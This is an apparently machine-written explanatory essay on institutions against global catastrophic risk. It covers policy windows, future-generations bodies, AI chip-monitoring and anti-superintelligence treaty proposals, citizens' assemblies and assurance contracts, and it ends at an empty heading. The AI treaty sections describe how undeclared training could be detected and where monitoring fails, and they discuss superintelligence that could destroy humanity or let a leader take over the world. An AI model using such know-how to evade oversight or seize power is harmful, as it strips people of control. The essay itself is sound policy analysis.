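# Is there still time to build new institutions against global catastrophic risk?

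## What it means for a window of opportunity to be open

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale. Definitions of "severe" vary, but *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses a common threshold, the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, which today would mean roughly 800 million deaths. Existential risks are the extreme cases, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report from the Global Priorities Project, also includes disasters whose survivors could never rebuild society. The most discussed candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Many who study these dangers argue that the world needs new institutions to contain them, and that time to build those institutions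 is running out.

An institution here means a lasting set of rules that shapes what states, firms or people do, with or without an organisation to run it. The treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons are both institutions, but their staffing and powers differ greatly. Rhodes and Kemp count around 500 staff at the organisation that oversees the chemical treaty, and inspections are among its core tasks. The biological treaty has a support unit of three people and no agreed system for verifying that its members comply. Institutional innovation means creating a new institution or giving an existing one powers it lacked, so adding a corps of inspectors to the biological treaty would count.

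The usual economic explanation for why states don't build protection against worldwide risks is that such protection is a public good, which means a country benefits from it even if it did not pay. Imagine twenty equal countries and a telescope network that would spot dangerous asteroids. The network costs $10 billion and is worth $40 billion to the world, or $2 billion to each country. A country that built it alone would lose $8 billion, but it would gain $2 billion if the others built it. So each country waits, and nobody builds a network that would have left the world $30 billion better off. The Global Priorities Project adds that free riding also happens across time, since most of those who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction are not yet born and have no vote. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*,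 also point to short election cycles and to government departments too busy with daily business to look at slow or shared dangers.

The theory predicts that countries will provide some protection, but too little. Suppose one of the countries stood to gain 30% of the total benefit. Its share, $12 billion, would exceed the cost, so it would build the network by itself. Real asteroid monitoring is rather like this, with national space agencies, prominently NASA, doing much of the work. The risk of nuclear war is harder to address because no single country can remove it for everyone. But states have sometimes overcome the temptation to free ride, most famously when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

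### Three tests of an open window

The window for an institution is open while people can still build it and it would still work once built. The institution must be technically possible, meaning that some rule would reduce the risk and people could follow it and check compliance with the tools they have. It must also be politically possible, meaning that those whose consent it needs would give it. Finally, its lead time, from the decision to build it until it works, must be shorter than the time left before the point of no return. After that point, this particular institution can no longer do its job, whatever anyone decides.

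The window closes before the point of no return because an institution takes time to build. If the point of no return is ten years away and the institution takes six years to build, the window closes in four years. A decision made after that is too late, even though nothing visible has happened.

*Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison for abrupt changes in the climate. It defines urgency as τ/T, where τ is the time a response takes and T is the time left to intervene. When the ratio exceeds 1, we have lost control. The paper measures an emergency by multiplying urgency by risk, which is the probability p of the bad outcome times its damage D: E = p × D × τ/T. The ratio is more useful than the product, because E grows without limit as T approaches zero and so is highest when prevention has become hopeless. Lenton and colleagues think action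 can still help at that stage, because the speed at which an ice sheet melts depends on how far warming overshoots the threshold. But slowing the damage is a different task from preventing it, and may need a different institution.

A hypothetical case shows how the tests can give different answers. Suppose a new desktop machine can assemble a virus from a computer file. Five factories make its one essential component, and an agency that inspected those factories and registered every buyer could keep the machines out of dangerous hands. Engineers expect a home-made substitute for the component in ten years, after which inspecting factories will achieve nothing. The agency would take six years to negotiate, staff and start. Today it passes the technical test and there is enough time to set it up, but it fails the political test because no government will let foreign inspectors in. Five years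 from now, an accident with one of the machines kills several thousand people, and every government changes its mind. The agency then passes the political test, but it would still take six years to set up, and the substitute is expected in five.

Is the window closed? Governments could hurry, by paying to borrow inspectors from an existing body and starting before the treaty is formally in force. In that case closing has meant a higher price. They could accept a register that misses the machines already sold, so that closing has meant a weaker institution. Once the substitute is on sale, no sum of money will make factory inspections work, and closing has meant impossibility, at least for this agency. (A scheme to screen sales of the chemicals the machine uses would have a window of its own.)

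Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these meanings, and it matters which one they can support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they should, and looks for changes that would make this "more difficult or even effectively impossible". A government can weigh the added difficulty of acting later against what it would learn by waiting, but that knowledge is no help if control has become impossible. Barnett argues that nobody may be able to tell in advance where the point of no return lies, so governments should act conservatively.

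### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument about when to control a technology comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when control is possible, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control gets harder because the technology becomes entrenched, as firms, workers and customers arrange their affairs around it and acquire an interest in defending it.

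Read as a prediction about timing, the dilemma is about whether people learn enough to act before the technology becomes too entrenched to change. There is a usable window only if they do, and in the strictest reading they never do.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes how societies have controlled risks both after a technology had spread and before its dangers were well understood. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, because a pollutant behaves the same whatever machine emits it. Regulators did clean up cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but engineers could build in layers of precaution without fully understanding the risk, because there were a limited number of sites or standard designs,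 the operators were competent and people dreaded an accident. When biologists first learned to splice genes in the 1970s, they knew even less about the possible dangers, but they paused the research while experts assessed it.

The nuclear case is awkward for Collingridge because it shows that a technology can be deeply entrenched and still quite governable. He treated large, expensive plants with long lead times as a prime example of technology that society cannot easily correct. These plants are hard to replace, but they are also hard to hide, and an inspector can visit all of them.

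The dilemma holds up better where the harm works by a mechanism nobody had suspected, as with the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, or where it depends on how millions of people choose to use a product. According to the article, control is also difficult for technologies without clear boundaries, including artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering. Its examples of successful pollution control depend on damage that builds up slowly and that nature can repair, whereas late regulation is little help against a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

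Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can cheaply reverse. Barnett similarly proposes that governments take fairly inexpensive steps now that would let them restrain AI development later. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge, with some justification, for paying little attention to institutions. We can use the dilemma to judge when a government might know enough to act, but not to explain how a government comes to act.

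### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave policy research the phrase "window of opportunity" in his 1984 study of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out the theory. Kingdon argued that policy emerges from three separate processes, rather than from officials noticing a problem, commissioning solutions and choosing the best. In the first, attention shifts abruptly from problem to problem, often after a disaster. In the second, researchers, officials and interest groups trade drafts for years until a proposal looks workable, affordable and acceptable. In the third, elections and public moods determine whether those in power have a motive to act. Major change happens when all three come together, usually because a determined person, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has been waiting with a finished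 proposal for a problem to attach it to.

Political openings are brief and hard to foresee, and most close before anyone uses them. They can return when another disaster or election renews attention, whereas a technical window may close for good. Preparation is therefore very important in this theory. If someone had drafted the treaty for the virus-printing machines in advance, cutting the agency's lead time from six years to four, the accident in year five would have left enough time to set up the agency.

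Preparation may matter less than Kingdon thought. Boyd and Wilson report that before Covid-19, New Zealand's decision makers had not contemplated closing the border or running managed quarantine, the measures that proved most effective. A frightened government improvised them, but it had full authority over its own territory. It is less clear that states could improvise an inspection agency together. Kingdon's theory, which originated in the United States, is weak on this question because there is no world president or congress to act when a window opens. Scholars have since applied the theory to dozens of countries and to the European Union, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the criticism that many of these studies define and measure its main concepts inconsistently. With terms that loose, a researcher can attribute any reform's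 success to an open window and any failure to a missing stream, so the framework is better at showing reformers what to have ready than at predicting when their chance will come.

### Critical junctures

Kingdon's windows open often, and many of them concern ordinary legislation. Historians of institutions have a stronger concept, the critical juncture. The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a period, short compared with how long its effects last, in which there is a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome in question. One of their examples is the side of the road on which Europeans drive. After some years of uncertainty, Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent, where it became the standard.

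Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to compare how critical two junctures were:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. For a juncture of one year and an outcome twenty years later, the score is about 1.0 if the choices of that year raise the outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and about 0.14 if they raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. Capoccia and Kelemen use the formula to clarify what someone claims by calling a moment decisive, and do not expect historians to calculate such scores.

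Anyone who claims that a window of opportunity is open has to say which institution it is open for, since a year that is critical for a country's party system may leave its constitution untouched. An open window also doesn't guarantee change. A critical juncture can end with the old arrangement back in place, and Capoccia and Kelemen insist that scholars study these cases along with those that end in change.

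They also distinguish junctures from tipping points, which matters for claims that a window is closing. When a cause accumulates, the probability of the outcome climbs steadily, and there is no single period when choices matter most. Two of the pathways Barnett lists, the spread of AI hardware and continued algorithmic progress (better methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing), look cumulative, whereas the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be an event. If the cumulative pathways dominate, "now or never" is the wrong description, because each year of delay makes things somewhat worse.

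Some scholars doubt that critical junctures matter much. On this gradualist view, institutions grow out of many choices that come along regularly, so missing one moment seldom rules out building an institution later. It is also hard to establish that a critical juncture is under way now, because P₁ and T₁ can be estimated from the historical record for 1794 but have to be forecast for the present.

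### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what is at stake and whether an unknown deadline is a reason to act early, but not when the deadline is. Formal models are more specific, because building one requires stating what each party can do and what it stands to gain, and some also quantify the loss from waiting. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a manageable model may leave out most of a complicated situation, and that someone still has to show that its mechanism operated in the real one. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as a model assumes, though the stakes are small and the players are not governments.

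A historical case proves that something was possible at least once. To learn why, researchers have to examine the options that leaders considered and rejected, and compare successes with near misses, because studying only successes makes success look easy. The cases are also not independent, since later negotiators know how earlier attempts turned out. Statistics on treaties cover more cases and are the best general guide to lead times, but they include only agreements that states concluded, few of which were meant to prevent a global catastrophe.

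Physical and technical measurements are the most direct evidence of whether a control would work and for how long. An analyst can count the factories that make a component and track how fast its price falls. To turn that trend into a date, the analyst must also assume a threshold, and Barnett argues that AI is too poorly understood to set one with confidence. Surveys of experts record informed belief, but the Global Priorities Project, citing one on when human-level AI will arrive, warned of small samples, selection bias and the unreliability of subjective opinion. Public polls give some indication of what is politically possible, but less of what a government would concede in a negotiation.

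Current attempts to build institutions are the most direct test of political will, but also the least finished. A government or company that signs an agreement may not keep it under pressure, and we can't find out until the pressure comes. A quiet period is only weak evidence that the commitment will hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about nuclear power, where a few decades with few deaths may be too short a record to judge a danger that is rare and very large.

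## The institutions and mechanisms proposed

Most proposals for new institutions tackle free riding, either between countries or between generations. Some would give people not yet born a voice in national politics. Others would have states inspect each other, pool dangerous research in one project, put the hardest choices to randomly selected citizens, or sign agreements under which no state has to act first. Expected lead times range from a few months for an online consultation to decades or even centuries for a new kind of parliament.

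### Bodies that represent future people

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill blame governments' neglect of the future on short election cycles, ignorance of what lies ahead and a preference for people alive today. They propose four remedies. Independent research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends. "Posterity impact statements", an extension of environmental ones, would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. A futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, serving for about two years on good salaries, would advise the legislature on behalf of future generations. The boldest proposal is a separate legislative house for the future. They think governments could start on the first three right away, but the house is a tentative ambition for "the coming decades and centuries".

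Research institutes have a respectable record. The US Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished it even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey found its reports useful or very useful.

Bodies with a mandate to speak for future people have fared worse. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 to examine bills, and the commission could also initiate them, according to a World Future Council paper (2016). *National Commission for Future Generations*, a profile by the NCSDs network of sustainable-development councils, mentions a claim that the commission had an informal veto over legislation. Parliament closed it in 2006. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) quotes the explanation that members objected to its cost and felt it had "too much authority to interfere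 in their work".

In Hungary, campaigners failed to get a similar office in 2000–2002 because it needed a two-thirds majority and the main opposition party would not support it. Parliament agreed in 2007. According to the sustainability project CONVERGE, the first ombudsman took office in 2008 and had a staff of about 40 by the end of that year. In January 2012 a new law made the ombudsman a deputy to a general human rights commissioner. FDSD reports that the deputy can give opinions on draft laws and hear petitions. The office therefore took about eight years to set up and kept its original form for less than four. In von Knebel's 2023 comparison of such institutions across countries, the Welsh commissioner was the most effective, although it can only review and advise public bodies and cannot block a law.

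These cases suggest that legislators have a reason to abolish a commissioner's post if it has the power to obstruct them, and can easily ignore a commissioner who can only advise. John and MacAskill would have professional associations rather than politicians choose the researchers, and would require legislators to read and answer their reports. This would make the researchers harder to ignore, but a parliament could still abolish an institution it had created. Impact statements could be misused to cause delay, as opponents of building projects have often done with environmental ones. Having an independent institute write the statements would make such misuse harder.

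*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, points out that it is also difficult to know what future people will want. This matters less for global catastrophes, because the collapse of civilisation would serve few conceivable interests of our descendants. The larger problem is that the benefits are slow and indirect. The *Longtermist institutional reform report*, from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, calls for institutions that can foresee and prevent existential risks "in the coming decades", but acknowledges that it is very hard to establish what broad political reforms are worth. If a particular technology can be controlled only within the next five years, a better-informed parliament may come too late.

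### Inspection agencies and control treaties

A commissioner in one country has no authority over a laboratory in another. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four linked institutions for frontier AI, meaning the largest models yet trained. The proposal draws on nuclear governance, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts which countries may have nuclear weapons.

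National regulation comes first. It would apply to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations (the training compute threshold), which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ and expects to rise. A company planning a larger training run would have to argue in advance that the run was safe, protect the model from theft and let auditors into its data centres. Eventually it would need a regulator's permission to release the model. To catch secret training, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with undeclared work.

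An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national regimes and check that governments enforce them. It would grow out of existing cooperation between government AI safety institutes, which would begin by testing models together and later try out inspections. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part, because only those whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. That agreement needs a registry with a unique number for every chip, followed by random audits to check that each is where its owner claims. (The fourth institution, a joint research project, appears below.)

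The plan depends on a narrow chip supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

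Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades" to build, as they did for nuclear energy. Each step is useful even if the next is never taken, so a government can start without believing in the whole scheme. But a country shut out of the chip market may build its own supply chain instead of accepting inspectors, and the longer the institutions take to build, the more time it has to do so.

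### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop frontier AI from advancing, possibly for decades, whereas Belfield would supervise it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles and defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

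The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, and could later admit others to it. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

**Training limits.** The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny, and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be unregulated. Existing models could stay in use, but with no more than 10²³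 operations of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations instead.

**Chips.** Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit follows from the training thresholds. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, while a large data centre could break the ban in an afternoon.

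| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Planned date of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Authorities would find the big sites from satellite images and electricity use, and the small ones from sales records, mandatory reporting and informants. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. That deadline is hard to reconcile with the timetable in the draft's appendix, which schedules the registration of clusters of about 16 chips for the second year. Inspectors could still cover most of the world's computing power quickly, because most chips are in relatively few large facilities.

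The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. Inside the data centres, inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so connecting them with slow cables would make training impractical but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras and rerun samples of the declared work. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off. Secure chips that monitor themselves would need another two to five years of development, and until then the system would rely on people on site.

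**Research limits.** The ban on research is the most contentious part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, a 243-fold reduction. That is below the monitoring threshold, and 16 chips could train the model in three days. The draft therefore prohibits or controls research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. It exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

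To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place foreign auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, which makes the task conceivable. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a handful of people testing an unfamiliar approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

**Inspections and enforcement.** A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, and would face at most 20 of these challenge inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, avoids this problem by letting an inspection proceed unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft compensates by having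 both countries run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

The coalition would start by imposing sanctions and visa bans on a violator. As a last resort, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, including in countries that never joined. They would have to explain each attack publicly and end it once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. These rules seem unlikely to restrain China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons and could each block a ruling against themselves.

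A government could turn chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would also give the authorities a narrow mandate and subject them to international oversight. How convincing this is depends on how soon one expects superintelligence, since someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now for very little benefit.

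The draft proposes moving from hotlines and joint declarations, through voluntary disclosure and trial inspections, to the full treaty, but it gives no dates for the stages. According to the draft, in late 2025 the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it immediately, but the political will did not exist. The draft concentrates on new training because existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. That assumption now looks weaker. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) described the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as crucial. If finished models can speed up the research, inspectors must also monitor what people use them for, which the draft says would be more invasive and might become impossible.

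### Joint research projects

Governments could also develop the dangerous technology together. The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Belfield proposes a more modest version, in which companies, the United States and its allies would form a partnership to train frontier models at a few highly secure sites. The partners would start with a pilot and increase their investment if it went well. They would then absorb the remaining separate projects and, finally, negotiate with adversaries.

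Belfield argues that rising costs will push development in this direction anyway. On 2024 trends, the largest training run of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Only the richest companies and states could afford that. A shared project might also be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one controlled by a single company or government.

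The main objection to a US-led project is that it leaves China out. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues fear that a drive for superintelligence would set one off. They do not think China is intent on racing yet, but a US-led project might persuade it to start. Belfield considers an alliance less threatening than a purely American effort, and its last phase would bring in the adversaries. By then, however, the allies would already have built the lead their rivals feared. Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that an international body knows no better than a company how to make superintelligence safe. They would allow a globally monitored project only once researchers had solved that problem.

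### Citizens' assemblies

All of these plans leave decisions to officials, experts or companies. A citizens' assembly instead brings together randomly selected members of the public, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland's 100-member assembly, established in 2016, prompted the referendum on removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The Swiss technical university EPFL has published 20 proposals on AI from an assembly of 40 people.

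*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes a worldwide process in stages. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and must never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions. Over several years, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly with the authority to replace the draft. This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown deadline, because some version exists at every stage and better ones can replace it if time allows.

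The quick part of the plan is feasible. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic used an automated interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in a week. But answering a chatbot is not deliberation, and the users of a few American products are not a fair sample of humanity. The models that summarise their answers are also biased. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 models with an international survey of values, in which the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them rather than throwing them out. The plan would also report results by region and use several models, to keep disagreements visible. Even so, AI companies would be running a consultation on how they should be governed. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential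 Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, also doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to oversee AI-assisted deliberation.

No court could enforce the assembly's result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. She also suggests that countries that refuse to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip deals. Governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, so the assembly would still need their support.

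Assemblies are also too slow for emergencies. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends them for judging how much risk a society should accept, which does not usually involve diagnosing a technical incident. Citizens could set the limits in advance, and inspectors could apply them. Organisers have taken some first steps. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, initially for climate. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI is trying to get public deliberation into international AI talks.

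### Assurance contracts and clubs

By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies had spoken in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. That month, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed that a global assembly set the pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the companies and governments are in a "stag hunt", a game in which all players do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will.

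Suppose two rivals each gain 4 if both slow down, while racing gains 3 whatever the other does and slowing down alone gains 0. If p is the probability that the other will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which beats racing only when p is above three quarters. Landemore and Tang want to raise p by using evaluators who can see inside the companies and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own limits will not reassure a rival, but an assembly independent of both companies and governments might.

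This works only if the game is a stag hunt. If the payoff for racing against a rival who has slowed down were 5, each side would race however much it trusted the other. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect the first country to reach superintelligence to be able to take over the world, and a government that believed this might well set the payoff at 5. Landemore and Tang answer that taking the lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. The disagreement is more about how dangerous AI is than about game theory.

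An assurance mechanism in the stricter sense is a commitment that binds each party only if enough others also commit. Many treaties have one built in. The Paris Agreement on climate took effect less than a year after it was adopted, once 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions had joined. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule and took more than seven years to come into force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force three decades after it opened for signature.

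In the earlier example, twenty countries would each gain $2 billion from asteroid telescopes that cost $10 billion. Under an assurance contract, every country promises $0.5 billion, payable only if all twenty sign. No country can free ride or risks paying for a network that never gets built. But a government that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing, so the contract may still fail.

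In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays signatories a bonus if too few others sign. For example, the organiser could ask each country for $0.55 billion and promise each signatory $0.1 billion if any country refuses.

| One country's choice | All 19 others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | +$1.5 billion | 0 |
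| Sign a dominant assurance contract | +$1.45 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Each country does better by signing the dominant contract, whatever the others do. All twenty should therefore sign, and the organiser collects $11 billion, spends $10 billion on telescopes and keeps the rest without paying any bonuses. But if one country refuses out of spite, the organiser owes the other nineteen a total of $1.9 billion in bonuses.

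Requiring every country to sign gives each one a veto. If fifteen signatures are enough, each signatory pays about $0.67 billion and gains a net $1.33 billion, while the five countries that don't sign get the full $2 billion without paying. The bonus still ensures that some countries sign, but every country would prefer to be one of the five that don't.

Clubs deal with this by penalising outsiders. William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed in 2015 that countries with an agreed minimum carbon price should put a tariff on all imports from countries without one. In the telescope example, any trade penalty above $0.67 billion makes joining the better choice. Tariffs also hurt the members who impose them and invite retaliation, and poor countries may see the club as a way to exclude them. Nordhaus replied that any country that accepted the terms could join, and that in his model fairly small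 tariffs were enough to keep a large club together, at least when the carbon price was moderate. Belfield's chip agreement and the draft by Scher and colleagues are also clubs of this kind, but they use access to AI chips instead of tariffs as the incentive to join.

Tabarrok's contract is harder to apply to AI. Someone would have to fund a bonus large enough to interest a superpower, and some authority would have to enforce the terms. Countries could deposit money for telescopes in advance, but ten years of restraint can't be handed over up front, so a government could sign, wait for its rivals to slow down and then cheat. An assurance contract can help when no country wants to go first, but the parties would still need inspectors to check for cheating.

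## Arguments that time is short, and the replies

Treaties and inspection agencies take years to build, and reforming parliaments may take decades. Whether that is too slow depends on how the danger and the opportunities to reduce it change over time. Some writers think the risk is exceptionally high now, or that the most useful options will soon disappear. Others expect the best opportunity to come after a disaster, or doubt that there is a deadline.

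### The time of perils

Many people who study extinction believe that the risk is far higher now than ever before, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, call this the time of perils hypothesis. The argument for haste also assumes that the risk will not fall by itself. If only new institutions can lower it, each year without them is another year at high risk, so we should build them as soon as we can.

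In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, mostly from human activity. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for extinction by natural hazards, which is more than 300 times smaller than Ord's figure. The comparison is rough because Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia, and Cremer and Kemp see no clear way to check the accuracy of his estimate.

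Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state of very low total risk, before it holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. They concede that almost nobody would choose a nuclear winter, so the objection is stronger for disputed futures, such as a world that gives up advanced technology.

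Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) gives a reason why the risk might stay high. Bostrom, also a philosopher, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. It could be a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone can make, a weapon that lets a state strike first without fear of retaliation, an experiment that goes disastrously wrong, or a product whose small harms add up to a global catastrophe.

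Bostrom describes drastic institutions: surveillance of everyone, police who intervene before a crime, and global governance through a world government, a dominant power or very robust cooperation between states. At the extreme, according to Cremer and Kemp, each citizen would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers who saw something dangerous could send drones or police. In some scenarios, this system would have to be running before anyone invented the dangerous technology.

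Suppose the chance of drawing a black ball is 1% a year and the protective system takes twenty years to build. The probability of drawing one before the system is ready is 18%, and starting a year later raises it to 19%. If the annual chance stays constant, each year of delay therefore increases the risk, but there is no deadline, because the case for starting would be just as good in any later year.

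The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the assumption that the risk will ever fall. In Jebari and Adler's summary, believers in the time of perils seldom say what would lower it, beyond something vague like "increased wisdom". If Ord's one-in-six estimate applied to every century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%. Saving humanity this century would then be worth much less than it seems, because another catastrophe would probably follow soon.

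We can see how much depends on this by calculating how many centuries humanity can expect to survive if the risk is one in six this century and constant across later centuries.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries, with this century's risk | Expected centuries, if we remove this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,333 | 10,000 |

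If the risk stays at one in six per century, removing this century's risk gains one century. If the risk later falls to one in 10,000, removing this century's risk gains 1,667 centuries. But an institution that permanently cut the later risk from one in six to one in 60 would gain 45 centuries even if it did nothing about the present risk. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens the case for one-off reductions in risk more than the case for lasting institutions. However, the 45-century gain depends on the cut being permanent, and institutions may not last, as the short history of Hungary's original ombudsman for future generations suggests.

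William MacAskill, who helped to propose a legislative house for the future, made a more general argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that the present probably isn't the most influential time there will ever be. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential century is one in 10,000 before we look at any evidence. Evidence a hundred times more likely to turn up in the most influential century than in any other would raise this to only about 1%. MacAskill also argued that people's ability to shape events has grown over time. If it keeps growing, altruists may do more good by saving their resources for later.

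The low starting probability is based on the assumption that every century is equally likely to be the most influential. That is doubtful, because only people who live before an extinction can prevent it, and early generations can close off options for all later ones. More importantly, the case for building an institution now doesn't require this to be the most influential century, only that the institution will be harder to build later or will come too late to work. For example, saving money for later generations doesn't preserve their chance to ban a weapon before anyone has built it.

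### Choices that harden early

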